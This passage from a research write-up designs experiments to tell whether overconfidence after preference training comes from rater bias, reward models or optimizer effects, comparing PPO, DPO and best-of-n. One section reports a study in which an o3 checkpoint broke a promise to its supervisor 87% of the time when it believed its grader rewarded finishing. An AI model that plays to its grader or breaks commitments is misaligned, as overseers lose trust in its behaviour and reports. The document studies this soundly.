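- a proper scoring rule, which rewards right answers and accurate stated confidence;
- random rewards, which depend on a coin flip for each response.

Neutralizing the ratings takes some care. The obvious method is to show raters two answers in the same wording, both plain or both hedged. But a reward model learns only from the difference between two rewards. Whatever a hedge adds or subtracts would cancel out, leaving the reward model free to acquire any bias about hedges. The experimenter should therefore copy each choice to pairs in which the wording differs. Suppose raters preferred answer 1 to answer 2. Let $g$ be the reward gap due to content and $t$ the extra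 reward for sure wording. The reward model trains on one pair in which answer 1 sounds surer and one in which answer 2 does, with a total loss of

$$-\log\sigma(g+t)-\log\sigma(g-t).$$

For any $g$, this is lowest at $t=0$, so the reward model does worse if it favors either wording.

The Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues is a suitable proper scoring rule because it penalizes a model equally for overstating and understating its chance of being right. Tan and colleagues constructed other proper rules that penalize overstatement less than understatement of the same size, and some that do the opposite. An honest report earns the most under all of these rules, but the trained models still tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

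Random rewards must be drawn again each time a response is sampled. If the same response always got the same score, the scores would amount to an arbitrary preference, and a correctly working optimizer would train the model toward it.

Human ratings are expensive, so a pilot study could simulate them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained and tested smaller reward models on them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models from language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The experimenter could add a known bonus for confident wording to the gold model's scores, then check whether the smaller reward models learned a bonus of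 the same size.

The simulated raters should sometimes disagree. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, because labels drawn at random gave noisier results. But with this rule a near-tie gets the same label every time, which would exaggerate raters' preferences in a study of confidence. The reward models also need a common scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Gao and colleagues rescaled theirs after the experiments, using held-out labels that preserved the gold model's uncertainty, but in this study the experimenter should rescale them before training any policy.

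### Optimizers with and without weight updates

The simplest optimizer is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The model's weights never change, so clipping, noisy updates and side effects of training can't affect the result. Selection can still concentrate the outputs. If the starting model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reward model always scores A higher, the best of four samples is B only when all four are B. The share of A is $1-0.4^4$, or 97%. Sampling confidence rises by 37 percentage points, although the model's token probabilities are unchanged.

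With random rewards, best-of-*n* returns an ordinary sample from the starting model, so the output distribution doesn't change. If PPO with random rewards produces a more confident model, the cause must be in the training process.

DPO and PPO would each run at three values of β, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01. PPO would then run again at each value with a higher upper clipping limit to limit entropy collapse. An entropy bonus is a less suitable control, because it changes the policy that training aims for. With a bonus of weight α, the optimal policy becomes

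$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If α equals β, the bonus halves the effect of every reward difference and also flattens the reference model. An experimenter who saw less overconfidence could not tell whether the bonus had corrected a training artifact or merely weakened the reward.

The proper scoring rule works only with PPO in this design. Best-of-*n* would need the right answer to compute the score, so it would select responses with hindsight. DPO would train on comparisons that record which response scored higher but not by how much. Suppose two responses give the same answer, one with 70% confidence and the other with 90%. The 90% response scores higher only if the answer is right. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the more confident response therefore scores higher 60% of the time, however high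 both confidence levels are. Training on such pairs would push stated confidence toward 100% even though the underlying score is proper.

The other four rewards work with all ten optimizer settings, so there are 46 combinations in total, and 42 of them require training. With three random seeds each, that makes 126 training runs, which is practical only with small models.

Copying more than the weights would reduce noise. When Park and colleagues tested clipping, their copies also shared the optimizer's internal state, the batch of training data, its order and the random seed, and differed only in their clipping limits.

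### Comparing models at the same distance and accuracy

For each model, the experimenter would measure token confidence, sampling confidence, stated confidence and hedging, along with accuracy and the KL distance from the starting checkpoint. Distance matters because a model that has moved further could have lost more of its calibration. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) shows that the divergence between two models limits how much their ECE can differ. In its experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, ECE rose as preference training continued. A short run on neutralized ratings might therefore look better calibrated than a long run on ordinary ratings only because it was short.

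The experimenter can avoid this by saving checkpoints throughout each run and comparing those at the same KL distance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, describes a similar comparison of reward and KL distance across 22 runs with different settings, measured every 100 training steps.

KL distance is a poor way to match different optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples moved it only about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 about 10. They warn that a policy can move far in directions that don't affect the reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially.

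Training can remove hedging while moving a model only a small KL distance from the original. If a model hedges a fifth of its answers and training removes the hedges but changes nothing else, the distance is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22 nats. The PPO runs in the DPO paper had KL targets of 3 to 12 nats. Two models at the same KL distance could therefore have received very different pressure to stop hedging. Experimenters comparing optimizers should also match models by reward-model score. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared this way.

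Researchers usually calculate the KL distance of best-of-*n* as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), the selected response beats an ordinary sample with probability $n/(n+1)$, and no policy at the same KL distance can raise that probability by even one percentage point. Best-of-*n* is a demanding control because it achieves nearly all the preference gain available at its KL distance.

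But the formula can badly overstate the distance when samples repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with two equally likely responses, where the true distance cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites proofs that the formula is an upper bound. Short factual answers repeat often, so the experimenter should use the 2024 paper's improved estimate.

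The models being compared also need to have the same accuracy, because a model that becomes more accurate can state higher confidence without being more overconfident. One method is to compare checkpoints with equal accuracy. These may have trained for different lengths of time, so a useful second check is to compare confidence only on questions where two models give the same answer, since their accuracy on those questions is identical.

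### What each explanation predicts

The table shows where overconfidence should rise above its starting level under PPO with a weak KL penalty. For hedging, a rise in overconfidence means that the model hedges less often than its accuracy warrants.

| Explanation | Ordinary ratings | Neutralized ratings | Checked ratings | Proper scoring rule | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters infer accuracy from tone | Hedging, stated | None | Little or none | None | None |
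| Raters like direct prose | Hedging | None | Hedging | None | None |
| Reward model exaggerates a dislike of doubt | Hedging, perhaps stated | None | Hedging, perhaps stated | None | None |
| Maximization under a weak KL penalty | Token, sampling | Token, sampling | Token, sampling, but less if accuracy rises | Token, sampling | None |
| Clipping and noise in training | Token, sampling | Token, sampling | Token, sampling | Token, sampling | Token, sampling |
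| Probabilities no longer scored as forecasts | Any may drift | Any may drift | Any may drift | Token, sampling may drift | Any may drift |

The next table gives the predictions for different optimizers, using ordinary ratings.

| Explanation | Best-of-*n* as *n* grows | DPO and PPO as β falls | PPO with a higher clipping limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favors sure wording, for any reason | Fewer hedges | Fewer hedges | Little difference |
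| Maximization under a weak KL penalty | Higher sampling confidence | Higher token and sampling confidence | Little difference |
| Clipping and noise in training | No effect | Sharpening at any β | Less sharpening |
| Probabilities no longer scored as forecasts | Token confidence unchanged | Token confidence may drift | Token confidence may drift |

Random rewards give the clearest test of whether the optimizer itself causes overconfidence. Entropy falls under random rewards with ordinary clipping, and Park and colleagues found that it falls even with a KL penalty. It is still unknown whether the models become overconfident. If token and sampling confidence rose under PPO while accuracy stayed the same, raters would not be necessary for that kind of overconfidence.

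The test questions for this arm should be new. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al.) discusses evidence that Qwen's math models had already seen a common benchmark. One hypothesis is that random rewards improved their scores by reinforcing memorized answers. High confidence in a memorized right answer is justified, so a contaminated benchmark could hide the harm from sharpening.

Neutralizing the ratings for tone is most informative when hedging and token confidence respond differently. If the model hedged as often as it did at the start but its token confidence was still too high, the raters' response to tone would explain the loss of hedging, something else would explain the excess token confidence, and a developer would need a separate remedy for each. If token confidence also returned to its original level, the signaling argument would explain more than expected, since raters never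 see token probabilities.

Checked ratings help identify why raters favor confident wording. If hedging recovers both in models trained on checked ratings and in those trained on neutralized ratings, raters had probably been inferring accuracy from tone. If it recovers only with neutralized ratings, raters may like direct prose, or the reward model may have exaggerated a small bias.

Sharpening alone could also remove hedges if the starting model hedges in only a minority of answers. The experimenter could test this by training a second checkpoint that initially begins most answers with the same hedge. Rewarding confident wording should make that hedge rarer, while sharpening should make it more common.

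### When two causes multiply each other

Suppose the experimenter obtains the following ECE values from four corners of the design. The numbers are invented.

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralized ratings | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary ratings | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The biased reward alone adds 0.05 and strong optimization alone adds 0.07. If the effects simply added up, both together would give 0.17, but the result is 0.30. The difference is the interaction:

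$$0.30-0.10-0.12+0.05=0.13.$$

The share of the overconfidence due to raters depends on whether we introduce the biased reward before or after strong optimization. Of the total increase of 0.25, the biased reward adds 0.05 (20%) if introduced first and 0.18 (72%) if introduced second. Averaging the two orders gives 46%, but that is a convention for dividing up the interaction, and we have no basis in the data for choosing it over another.

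Starting from 0.30, neutralizing the ratings would remove 72% of the increase, and weakening the optimization would remove 80%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either remedy would also eliminate the interaction between ratings and optimization. A developer could therefore choose whichever remedy reduces usefulness less.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured on an additive or a multiplicative scale. The biased reward doubles the ECE under weak optimization, and strong optimization multiplies it by 2.4 under neutralized ratings. If the two effects multiplied, the ECE with both the biased reward and strong optimization would be 0.24, leaving only 0.06 unexplained. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and should also report average confidence minus accuracy.

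Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because the errors in all four corners combine. If each corner has a standard error of 0.02 across training runs, the interaction has a standard error of 0.04. An interaction of 0.13 would be clearly distinguishable from noise, but one of 0.05 would not.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests that the reward and the strength of the penalty interact in their effect on tone. With a weak penalty, a slight bonus for confident wording can lead the model to word nearly all its answers confidently, but a weak penalty has no effect on tone if the reward is neutral about it.

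Causes don't always interact strongly. In Park and colleagues' single-update test, the two clipping limits together lowered entropy by 0.00094 nats, close to the sum of their separate effects, 0.00103 nats. But both limits are part of one optimizer, so the test provides little evidence about how a biased reward and an optimizer would combine.

### What could distort the comparison

Supervised fine-tuning may lower a model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the same data. The longest fine-tuning lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats and raised the success rate from 15.1% to 18.7%. They then trained every version with the same 400 steps of GRPO. On a small set of test problems, the least fine-tuned version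 had 4.3 times the entropy of the most fine-tuned version at step 10 and 12.3 times at step 400.

The most accurate starting checkpoint therefore produced the worst result. Its best Pass@10 during GRPO was 0.481, compared with 0.806 for the version with the least fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu attribute this partly to a loss of training signal. A group of responses provides no signal for GRPO if all of them earn the same reward. With eight responses per group and a success rate of *p*, this happens with probability $(1-p)^8+p^8$. The success rate of the most heavily fine-tuned model had fallen to 2% by step 200, so about 85% of its groups provided no signal.

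Adding a KL penalty did not rescue this model. Label smoothing, a change to fine-tuning that spreads probability over more tokens, made the starting model more accurate but lowered its best Pass@10 during GRPO to 0.214. Restoring entropy is evidently not enough if the added variety is unhelpful. In a larger DeepSeek model, by contrast, longer fine-tuning lowered entropy from 0.399 to 0.185 nats but hardly changed the results after GRPO.

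The study shows how a comparison between unrelated models could go wrong, although it did not measure confidence. If the model trained on ratings had much more fine-tuning before the reward training than the model trained on random rewards, an observer could blame raters for a loss of entropy that began during fine-tuning. Starting every run from the same checkpoint prevents this error. To test whether the results depend on the starting entropy, the experimenter would have to repeat at least the four corners from a checkpoint with more fine-tuning.

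Reward-model errors can also be mistaken for an effect of tone. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against a learned reward first raised the gold score and then lowered it. If accuracy fell in the same way while confidence stayed constant, overconfidence would grow even though the reward did not favor confidence. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

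This problem especially affects the comparison between ordinary and checked ratings. Raters with an answer key make fewer mistakes, so the same number of comparisons should produce a more accurate reward model. Aouad and colleagues note that a reward model's accuracy also depends on the amount of preference data. The experimenter could therefore discard some of the checked comparisons until both reward models are equally accurate on new pairs of answers. If checked ratings still reduced overconfidence, the improvement would not be due merely to a more accurate reward model.

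Length is another possible distortion, but a length penalty would not solve the problem because it also discourages hedges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not prevent DPO-style methods from exploiting errors in preference data and might have made the exploitation worse. It's better to record length and, as in the rating experiment, include wordings of equal length.

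The same paper found that smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A small model might therefore learn to avoid hedges where a larger one would learn something closer to being right. Gao and colleagues found more encouraging results when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL distance, with similar gaps between the learned and gold rewards. The practical compromise is to run the full design on a small model and repeat its four corner conditions on a large one.

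### A test for learned grader-pleasing

Two models that have both stopped hedging may have learned different things. One may have acquired a habit of answering without hedges, while the other may have learned to infer what its grader likes and supply it. The second model might hedge in an evaluation that seems to reward caution and sound sure everywhere else. Researchers could not use the four confidence measures to tell the models apart if they tested them only in settings that resemble training.

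In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this kind of difference. They changed a model's beliefs about its grader, then checked whether the model's behavior changed to match. To instill a belief, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treated the belief as true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but left out how AI models responded, because the model might have imitated those responses.

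Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies with opposite conflicts. In one, the grader wants a certain feature and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, wants its opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If a share $a$ of the first copy's outputs have the feature and a share $b$ of the second copy's do, the measure is the difference in log odds:

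$$\Delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified that authority in most cases.

They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed those preferences. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one, measured in log-odds.

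Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to side with the grader on coding style during training. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to all instilled beliefs.

To adapt the test to confidence, an experimenter would write one set of documents in which graders reward confident answers and users want to see doubt, and a second set with these preferences reversed. She would train one copy of the model on each set, ask both copies the same factual questions, and compare their hedging and stated confidence. If the model had only learned a habit of sounding confident, both copies should sound equally sure. The first copy should sound surer if the model had learned to give graders what they prefer. The test would show what the model learned from the reward but not whether the reward was biased, because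 either outcome is compatible with a rater incentive.

Models trained on random rewards would be a useful control, because tracking the grader's preferences did not increase their reward. Their gap should stay the same as at the starting checkpoint. Token confidence could be a second control, since there is no obvious reason for a belief about preferred wording to change the probabilities of the letters A to D.

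Documents about doubt might make every copy hedge more, so the experimenter should rely on the difference between copies. In the o3 experiment, both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its usual level, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also caution that the tendency can depend on context, and suggest that a model trained with RLHF may be most aware of its grader in conversation. A test of confidence should therefore use ordinary chat questions as well as exam questions. A small model may have no clear concept of its grader, so finding no gap in one would be weak evidence about a larger model.

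### Which parts of the design exist already

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) came close to testing whether a biased reward affects token confidence. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and a bonus for words that express certainty. The ECE of the model's token confidence on exam questions was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterward, a difference that was not statistically significant.

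The null result is hard to interpret. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so it may have rarely produced the behavior the reward was meant to reinforce. The reward also gave a small bonus for hedging, which partly opposed the bonus for certainty. With only 1,000 test questions, the 95% interval for the final ECE ran from 0.082 to 0.135, wide enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The neutral comparison used supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO, so the two models differed in both reward and optimizer. Sahoo did not report hedging or stated confidence, which a reward for confident words should affect first.

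Other studies fill individual cells more cleanly.

| Comparison | Study | What it measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and corrected rewards, with PPO and DPO | Leng and colleagues | Stated confidence | Hedging, token and sampling confidence |
| Biased reward with GRPO, neutral supervised fine-tuning | Sahoo | Token confidence | Both rewards with the same optimizer |
| Random rewards with different clipping limits | Park and colleagues | Entropy | Confidence at equal accuracy |
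| A proper scoring rule with different optimizers | Bereket and Leskovec | Stated confidence | Other rewards |
| Correctness reward with and without a Brier term | Damani and colleagues | Stated and token confidence | Different optimizers |

Bereket and Leskovec's study gives the most direct evidence that the optimizer can matter when the reward is fixed, since standard GRPO produced overconfidence under a proper scoring rule and PPO did not. PPO-M comes closest to changing the reward while keeping the optimizer fixed. However, it trains the reward model to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, so the reward is not quite neutral with respect to confidence.

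No published study appears to have measured the confidence of policies trained on ratings that differ only in whether the raters had an answer key. None seems to have measured confidence under best-of-*n* selection either, or after changing the reward together with β or entropy control. Researchers therefore have no estimate of how biased ratings and strong optimization interact. Leng and colleagues have released their code, so the easiest first step may be to train their ordinary and corrected versions at two values of β and measure hedging, token confidence and sampling confidence as well as the numerical confidence the models state.
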